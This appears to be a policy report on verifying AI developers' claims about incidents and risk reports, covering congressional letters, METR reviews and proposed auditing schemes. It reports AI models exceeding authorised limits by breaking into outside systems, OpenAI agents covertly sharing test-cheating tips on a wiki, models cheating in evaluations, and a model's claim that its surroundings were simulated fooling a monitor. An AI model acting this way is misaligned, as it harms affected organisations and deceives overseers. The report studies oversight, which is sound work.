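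Some of the questions were well chosen. The members asked whether Anthropic believed it had now identified every unauthorised action its models had taken during tests, and on what basis, which the July post had left open. They also pointed out that the "operational failure" explanation seemed to rest on the models' written reasoning, and that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the explanation in other ways, for example by examining the models' internal activity or by running them again with the evidence changed.

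The members could not force an answer. They belonged to the minority party and wrote as individuals, not for a committee, so they could not back the letter with a subpoena.

### The reply

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. According to the newsletter thezvi, it told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It repeated the assurance about its safeguards and mentioned follow-up experiments, but gave few of their results.

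The company did not release the logs. It said in July that it had to protect the affected organisations and that it would work to make more transcripts available. Such logs can contain passwords and stolen data, so it is reasonable not to publish them, but that does not rule out letting a few people read them in private. Anthropic was already arranging for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to see all the transcripts. The members had requested public release, the easiest kind of access to refuse, and might have done better to ask for a private reading too.

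On August 31, one week after the reply, Anthropic gave the public a different account. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to an operational failure and "two alignment issues". One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company called these findings preliminary.

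Casar wrote back on September 2, calling the reply insufficient and saying that Anthropic had failed to fully answer most of the questions. The company had not said how often in the past year a model used internally had exceeded its authorised limits, or whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Casar (2026) called the claim about safeguards "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate while you withhold the logs". He asked for full answers by September 15.

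### A fourth incident and a new explanation

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It happened in January, three months before the case the company had described as the earliest. The July search, carried out by an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic does not say which day, so it is unclear whether anyone at the company knew about the incident when it replied to Congress on August 24.

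The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This is better evidence than the July search that the list of incidents is complete, but finding four known cases is a modest test. The designers of the company's search already knew what those four looked like, and a search that caught only half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

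A search run by an AI model may also share a weakness that Anthropic found in one of its monitoring systems. When the company tried this monitor on the most serious incident, which involved a model called Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the written reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. An overseer can make the same mistake by relying on an official's explanation of the records.

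Anthropic also reported experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the targets were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

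The House members had asked about these kinds of tests in August. They could not run the tests, but their question was about the weak point in the company's account, a month before the company published a correction.

The words "misaligned goals" in Anthropic's reply to Congress can be defended, because the company still says it found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned task. But a reader of the letter would have taken the sentence to mean that little was wrong with the models, and a week later the company was saying something different. Its experiments were already under way when it replied. At best, Anthropic gave Congress a firm conclusion too early, and at worst, the sentence was literally true but misleading. The documents don't show which, because they don't record what its drafters knew.

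Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later included the sentence in a list of criticisms and said that Anthropic had walked it back. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei agreed in a public reply that this and two other items could have been handled better. He argued that the company's costly safety measures, such as delaying the general release of its Mythos models, far outweighed the items Calvin listed.

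The assurance about safeguards has held up better. Anthropic ran the filters used on three newer models over the transcripts of the first three incidents and reported that they would have blocked all three. A separate safeguard in its coding product would have stopped two. The company also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can now read the evidence in one case. But Anthropic chose which filters to test and ran the tests itself.

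Outside testers found one case independently. On August 4 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. The institute held the records of those tests, and Anthropic had to respond to them. But such testing depends on the developer's consent. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

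### OpenAI and the German wiki

In another incident, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) used a nearly dormant German website for about two months in 2026 to exchange tips on cheating in their tests. The public learned of this from Reuters on September 4, and OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards.

Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. As Nolan reports the two statements, the denial does not fully address the accusation, which was about executives. The company did not say when it had learned of the incident.

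OpenAI was answering questions from Congress during those weeks. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar had asked the company whether it knew of any similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. OpenAI's reply of August 31 mentions "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but Casar (2026) complained that the company did not describe these activities or say how many there were. The footnote may or may not refer to the wiki incident. If the employees' account is right, at least some people at OpenAI knew about the incident when the company sent the reply, though the people who wrote it may not have known.

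On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Outsiders cannot tell without the date, because the report could have reached the Commission weeks before the Reuters story or the morning after it.

OpenAI also may not have been required to report the incident to anyone. Nothing in American law seems to have required it. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to property. Taking over a website that hardly anyone used does not clearly count as either, and it is debatable how far these duties apply to a developer's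 internal tests. OpenAI may have reported it to be safe. If a report was required, the deadline ran from the date the company became aware of the incident, a date it has not given.

OpenAI argued that the wiki incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for what to report. This defence has some merit, because a company that runs millions of tests cannot announce every odd result and needs a rule for deciding which ones matter. But the members of Congress had asked a direct question, which OpenAI did not need an industry standard to answer. OpenAI promised to publish a reporting framework, and by the end of September it had disclosed nine incidents of misalignment, according to *Last Week in AI #345* (2026).

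The two companies' experiences may discourage other developers from disclosing incidents. Anthropic searched for incidents, disclosed them within a week of finding them and received 17 hostile questions. OpenAI would have faced no consequences for its silence about the wiki if its employees had not talked to reporters. Some regulators in other industries offer leniency for self-reports to avoid discouraging disclosure in this way.

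### How unchecked statements travel

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites, including some belonging to government agencies. It considered these cases less severe than the earlier ones and said their effects were minimal.

The White House responded the same day with a statement from the Super Intelligence Force, its new unit for overseeing AI. The unit said that Anthropic had contacted it "earlier today" and told it that "the activity has ceased, and there is no ongoing similar activity". Ghaffary reproduces the statement in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

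The statement attributed the claim to the company, but a claim that appears under the White House's name can easily be taken for a government finding, especially once somebody shortens it. The unit had had the details for less than a day, so it could hardly have verified them, and the White House added no evidence of its own. "No ongoing similar activity" also implies that nothing had been missed, yet Anthropic had overlooked an incident in July and found this new group only in late September. The company did have a plausible basis for saying that the activity had stopped, because it had restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

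One detail had independent support. That morning the Philadelphia Police Department had announced that it had received a tip about a homicide from a Claude model, which claimed to have seen someone matching a description. The police had the tip in their own files, so they could confirm that case without relying on Anthropic, but they could not confirm that it was the only one.

On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a private briefing from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Warner, Rudd said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours" during an authorised test. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, quoted Warner accurately, but people on social media repeated the quote without the context, and it became a story about a real breach of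 the NSA.

Joshi corrected this ten days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. His correction settled only whether the break-in was authorised. The NSA has published no statement about the test, so the public has only Senator Warner's memory of what a general told him. Nobody without clearance can find out which systems the test covered, how well defended they were or what counted as breaking in. Warner was using the story to argue for faster testing of new models before release, so he had a reason to choose a vivid example, though it may still be accurate.

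### Private briefings and a list of names

Developers also spoke to legislators in private. *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, held a closed meeting on March 18 with members of the House Homeland Security Committee from both parties. They discussed how others can copy advanced AI systems and how sensitive technology crosses borders. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, so it had an obvious interest in seeming responsible and useful to national security. What Clark said may still have been true, but a favourable impression from the meeting was weak evidence because the company would have tried to make one either way.

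House staff attended classified briefings in April. Because the briefings were classified, staff could not ask an outside expert whether what they heard made sense.

In the spring Anthropic gave the executive branch something firmer to check, a written list of 111 organisations that were due to receive early access to Mythos, and officials approved them. The company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. Anthropic took days to identify them, according to two unnamed White House officials in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China.

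A person close to Anthropic, also unnamed, denied that the company had withheld a partner's name and said it had shared the name with national security partners. Both accounts could be true if the name reached one part of the government and not another. Neither side seems to dispute that the first list no longer covered everyone with access, so the officials could have checked all 111 names on it and still missed the one that later worried them.

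This episode also shows that developers risk more than fines. On June 12, after Amazon warned of a weakness in Anthropic's newest model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic took its two most advanced models off the market within hours. The officials said the incomplete list had already damaged their trust in the company and led them to consider export controls. Losing a flagship product for even a few days could cost far more than California's $1 million fine. But export controls are a poor substitute for a rule against misleading statements, because a company cannot easily predict which omission will lead to them.

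### Which claims held up

The table sorts the main claims by what someone other than the speaker could establish about them, or by what the speaker later changed. Corrections include those a company made voluntarily.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude model sent a tip to a police department | Confirmed | The police had received it and announced it themselves |
| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board | Confirmed | Reuters reported it before OpenAI acknowledged it |
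| OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the wiki | Confirmed, except for the date | The Commission said so |
| Anthropic's models caused three incidents, the earliest in April | Corrected | Anthropic found a fourth, from January |
| A misconfiguration best explains those incidents | Corrected | Anthropic's later experiments pointed to faults in the models as well |
| 111 organisations would have early access to Mythos | Corrected | Anthropic disclosed about 50 more |
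| Mythos breached the NSA | Corrected | It was an authorised test |
| Anthropic's public safeguards would have blocked the first three incidents | Still uncheckable from outside | Only the company's own tests support it |
| There were no other incidents as severe | Still uncheckable from outside | The company searched its own transcripts |
| The activity on government websites has ceased | Still uncheckable from outside | The White House relayed the company's word |
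| Mythos entered almost all the classified systems in hours | Still uncheckable from outside | The test is secret |

In each confirmed case, someone outside the company already had a record of the event. Anthropic made three of the corrections after rechecking its own records. None of the corrections came from checks by Congress, though members' questions may have encouraged Anthropic to look harder before it corrected the explanation it had given them.

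Some of the uncheckable claims could be made testable fairly easily. An outside laboratory could run Anthropic's filters on the transcripts if the company supplied both. The Commission could resolve much of the argument over whether OpenAI kept information from Congress by publishing the date the wiki report arrived.

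## What have outside reviewers of AI developers' risk reports been able to confirm?

In a risk report, an AI developer makes its case for how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic has published several since October 2025 and has let METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, check parts of them against evidence the public cannot see.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR has no fee to lose, unlike Gujarat's pollution auditors, but it could lose that access. The developers also choose their own reviewers, which worries some of the experts mentioned in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

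METR grades the issues it raises by their likely effect on a report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a supporting claim but does not overturn the main conclusion, and a critical issue probably would.

### The pilot review of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude models might act on their own, against the company's wishes, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. Its general reasons for reassurance were that the main model, Claude Opus 4, was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous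 goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, a critical review by a team inside Anthropic, samples of data from earlier tests and answers from staff. METR also listed the assumptions it wanted to rely on, such as that no training had quietly weakened the abilities it was assessing, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one.

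In one answer, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down a bad intention may learn only to stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, so a penalty for lying would probably not have prevented the mistake.

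METR had less success checking the answers with employees. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. But METR had completed only one interview by the time it finished its review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. If one in five of the relevant staff had known of something that contradicted the checklist, an interview with one randomly chosen person would still have had an 80% chance of missing it. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of growth in the effective computing power behind its models, which affected METR's view of how capable Opus 4 was.

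METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be pursuing bad goals by something like instinct, without writing anything testers would notice. METR thought this unlikely, based on earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

It also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents, so that its reports of finding none would be more convincing. Nine months later, Anthropic searched the records of its security tests and found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

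### The Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again called the risk very low but not negligible. METR could read the five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found several of the claims behind it weak.

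METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. A model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, and METR thought Anthropic had not studied this closely enough. METR had also found the model cheating in 19 runs of its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had checked the two models differently.

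METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes too late to help decide whether to release a model.

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not yet do a researcher's job was a survey of 16 employees. Three first answered that the model could likely be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two that it already could. Anthropic followed up with those five, all of whom changed their answers, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made to do this within three months. The five may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. If Anthropic did not also go back to the employees who had given reassuring answers, the follow-up could only reduce the number of worrying ones.

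Anthropic had given the original answers in another public document, so METR did not need private access to find this discrepancy. A congressional aide could have found it in an afternoon by comparing the two documents.

Private access sometimes made METR more doubtful of Anthropic's results. Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in one set of experiments measuring whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than the published score implied, so METR worried slightly less about that ability. But METR also became slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

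### What changed after review

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its Opus 4.6 review on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had not specified, in testable terms, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. During the pilot, the number of issues had fallen from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor.

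Review therefore changed much of what Anthropic told the public, but not the main conclusion of either report. The counts probably overstate how much the evidence improved, because reviewers can drop an objection when a company merely explains itself better. For example, METR dropped one point after Anthropic confirmed that the model's score on a particular test was low, though Anthropic had not run a new test.

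METR published reviews of both the original and revised reports, and recommended that readers use its review of the original. METR had already helped improve the revised report, so its review of the original is a better guide to how far to trust a report that nobody outside has reviewed.

A company may also check its own records more carefully when it expects an outside review. Anthropic, for example, found the fourth break-in by its models because it was preparing for METR's review.

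### A conclusion without enough support

METR's next review, in May 2026, was less favourable. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development in any field. METR again saw non-public material, and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

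Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, with answer options that were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic counted one missing answer as negative, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by May it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. An overseer told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not have known that the company's own argument had failed. METR's updated review took Anthropic's planned revisions into account and still found the support inadequate.

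### Low risk for a reason that may not last

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic lists several limitations in that section, including that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

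*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, because the review began before Anthropic offered METR wider access. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

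METR's agreement in October applied to the models of that summer and is much weaker evidence about more capable ones. If a model's risk is low only because its capabilities are limited, reviewers have to reassess the risk whenever capabilities increase.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk, which makes the verdict weaker evidence. Suppose an overseer is 80% confident beforehand that the risk is low, and that the methods always give a verdict of "low" when the risk is low, but also do so 60% of the time when it is not. The verdict then raises the overseer's confidence only to 87%.

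### An error that Anthropic found itself

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that the automated filters it uses to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap it did not notice for eleven months. It corrected its earlier rating of the risk from weapons of known types upwards, though not above "low", according to ai.rud.is.

The developer apparently believed the filters were working when it published the earlier report. If so, the error was honest, and neither an oath nor California's ban on false statements would have prevented it. Comparing the report with the developer's emails would probably not have exposed it either. An overseer would have had to check whether the filters worked.

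Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a correction that made its earlier rating look too optimistic. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other awkward disclosures from the report that contained the correction, including that training had again put grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which METR had asked about in a follow-up question in 2025. But corrections do not show how many mistakes remain, because a company that finds half of its errors can publish very similar corrections to one that finds nearly all of them.

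### What a redaction statement tells a reader

Anthropic redacts its own risk reports, and it has also had the right to redact METR's reviews, which draw on confidential information. METR therefore publishes redaction statements on whether Anthropic used this right and whether METR's conclusions depend on any redacted material.

Without such a statement, a reader cannot tell whether the reviewers found little or found a lot and had to leave it out. The table summarises what METR has disclosed about its main publications.

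| Publication | Changes the company required to METR's text | Importance of the missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | None | Anthropic's own report omitted some figures that METR had relied on |
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | METR reworded one minor objection | No major conclusion depended on it |
| Four-company report, 2026 | Noted in the text where important | None important, apart from those noted |
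| Misalignment review, October 2026 | None | Anthropic's own report omitted examples that made METR trust one safeguard less |
| Study of research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence | Central to the conclusions |

A review can therefore have "no redactions" even if the company has cut important passages from the report under review. In the two earliest cases, METR also judged whether Anthropic's cuts to its own report were fair, and mostly thought they were. It accepted, for instance, that details of how the company trains its models would help competitors. But it persuaded Anthropic to publicly describe the kind of information in the missing figures. It also thought that part of one passage in the Opus 4.6 report could have been published with little harm.

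METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise that assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. According to the redaction statement, no company withheld anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers still have to trust METR to describe the evidence honestly, but if it has, they can see most of what its conclusions rest on and decide whether they agree.

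### When the conclusion is public and the evidence is not

Readers of METR's November study are in a much weaker position. METR spent about 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic supplied scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and internal staff surveys, and METR held about 15 interviews.

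METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with considerable uncertainty.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that it submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. The company let METR publish its main conclusions freely, but removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

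Some of the numbers are public. On an index of benchmark results, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Readers have much less information about future progress, which matters more. METR saw no significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Outside experts therefore cannot find out which facts changed METR's view, or whether those facts would change their own.

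METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. The redaction statement makes readers aware of this problem, but they still cannot examine the redacted evidence themselves.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had described the drawbacks of such secrecy in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she does not think outsiders should also have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She argues that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish, and that scientists outside the industry need the same information to help set standards. If evaluators publish only a verdict, it is also hard to tell a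 rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, so a developer can more easily get away with choosing the lenient one.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

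The argument about risk is serious, regardless of Anthropic's commercial interest in secrecy. But because of that interest, it matters how much of the redacted material would help a competitor, and someone who has not seen the material cannot tell.

thezvi supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought legislators should want to see METR's full report. A committee could check the evidence by reading the report in private, without giving competitors information they could use, though it would need staff who could follow the analysis.

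### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor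 of 1.97.

The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best guess, so it was not a lie, but most readers would not have taken it to mean "about 1.97, and possibly more". KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An overseer with only the public version could not have known this, because that version omitted how close and how uncertain the estimate was.

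### Who controls what reviewers publish?

A dispute became public in October 2026, when Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern about leaking trade secrets. According to a later Reuters story carried by NDTV, the companies and reviewers found this hard to settle because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky a model is. For example, the way a company trains its models is valuable to competitors, but it also affects whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted.

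METR responded on October 14 by proposing that all developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators say when material had been redacted or their access limited. The terms would still let companies protect secrets, as long as readers knew that something was missing.

Anthropic announced the next day that it had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the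 models' architecture.

This was a considerable change, because Anthropic had held a general right to veto METR's review in March. It still held one over the misalignment review published on October 20, which METR had begun under the old terms. Anthropic vetoed neither review. But if a developer can block critical reviews, the published ones may all be favourable even if every reviewer is honest. Anthropic had reduced this problem in March by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have suspected a veto if no review had appeared.

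Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, although Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

Private interviews are useful only if employees feel safe enough to be frank. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 and describes the company as "feeling forced" to do so. In the same week David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised the industry's safety culture.

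If employees lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, their colleagues are likely to say less in later interviews. A dismissal for another cause, such as misusing confidential information, can be justified, but it may also make staff more cautious if they do not know the reason. An evaluator should therefore give less weight to an absence of complaints at such a company than at one where people can speak without fear.

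## How would the proposed systems for independent verification of AI developers work?

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic invited it to. Several proposals would set up a regular system of such reviews, and some would make them compulsory. Private auditors could examine AI developers and state how thoroughly they had checked, as accountants do. The government could license private bodies to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Outside evaluators could work inside the companies, as METR has begun to do at Anthropic. Public officials could also test the models themselves.

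The table uses the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, as its example of licensing.

| Design | Who checks | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who sees the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI auditing | Private auditors | Usually the developer, but somebody else pays at the higher levels | From queries to almost everything, depending on the level | Directors and sometimes regulators see the full report, and the public a summary | Whatever customers, insurers or regulators decide |
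| Licensed verification | A private body with a federal licence | The developer chooses and presumably pays | Records, staff and systems that the body reasonably needs | The government and the developer at the same time, and the public with redactions | Recommendations, or a government order to stop in an emergency |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working in the company | The developer chooses, and some evaluators take no payment | Much like an employee's | The developer, then the public with redactions | Nothing automatic |
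| Government testing | Public employees | The government | Whatever the law gives or the developer allows | The government, which may keep it secret | Advice or a ban, depending on the law |

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience but also stand to gain from greater demand for such work.

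Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, indicating how much the auditors had taken on trust. The costs in the table are the proposal's rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Anything the company hides, and abilities that take skill to draw out |
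| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, samples of logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of every model, and any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several separate audit teams | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

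After querying a system for three weeks, a level 1 auditor might report that it found no evidence the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The value of that statement depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked, as with an accountant's limited assurance. A level 2 auditor could say that it had repeated some of the company's own tests with the same results, and that the company had followed its release procedure. It would also check that the model it examined was the one customers use.

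The largest step is from level 2 to level 3. Up to level 2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At level 3, they try to rule out most deception, for example by accounting for the company's computing power to check that it has not secretly trained a large model. Someone other than the company would also have to pay them. Level 4 would suit an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

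In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at level 1 and would be ready for level 2 by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 for the leading companies. METR's 11-week study of AI research at Anthropic, which used interviews and internal records, seems closest to level 2.

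An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from correct findings about one of its models, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The public chatbot may be well protected while staff use a riskier model internally, or the company may loosen a filter the week after the audit. The break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in tests with the usual safeguards switched off, so even a flawless audit of the public product could have missed them. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore examine the whole company and withdraw a conclusion once the facts behind it change.

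### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed or designated private body that checks AI systems against set criteria. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which the government decides what counts as safe enough and competing IVOs check whether a system meets that standard. Fathom, the idea's main advocate, compares this to crash-testing a car rather than auditing the manufacturer's paperwork. It would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms, with legal clarity and access to insurance as the rewards.

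The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make a version of this system compulsory for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies meet these thresholds. Each would hire a licensed IVO "of its choice", according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

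At least every six months, the IVO would send its report simultaneously to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the IVO another seven to say whether they were adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

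The consequences are weaker when there is no emergency. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but the bill does not list ignoring the IVO's recommendations as a violation. The Under Secretary could require some corrections through regulations.

The standard is also vague. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each IVO would propose its own methods for judging this, and the Under Secretary would approve them. Two licensed IVOs could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model, and the developer would choose which to hire.

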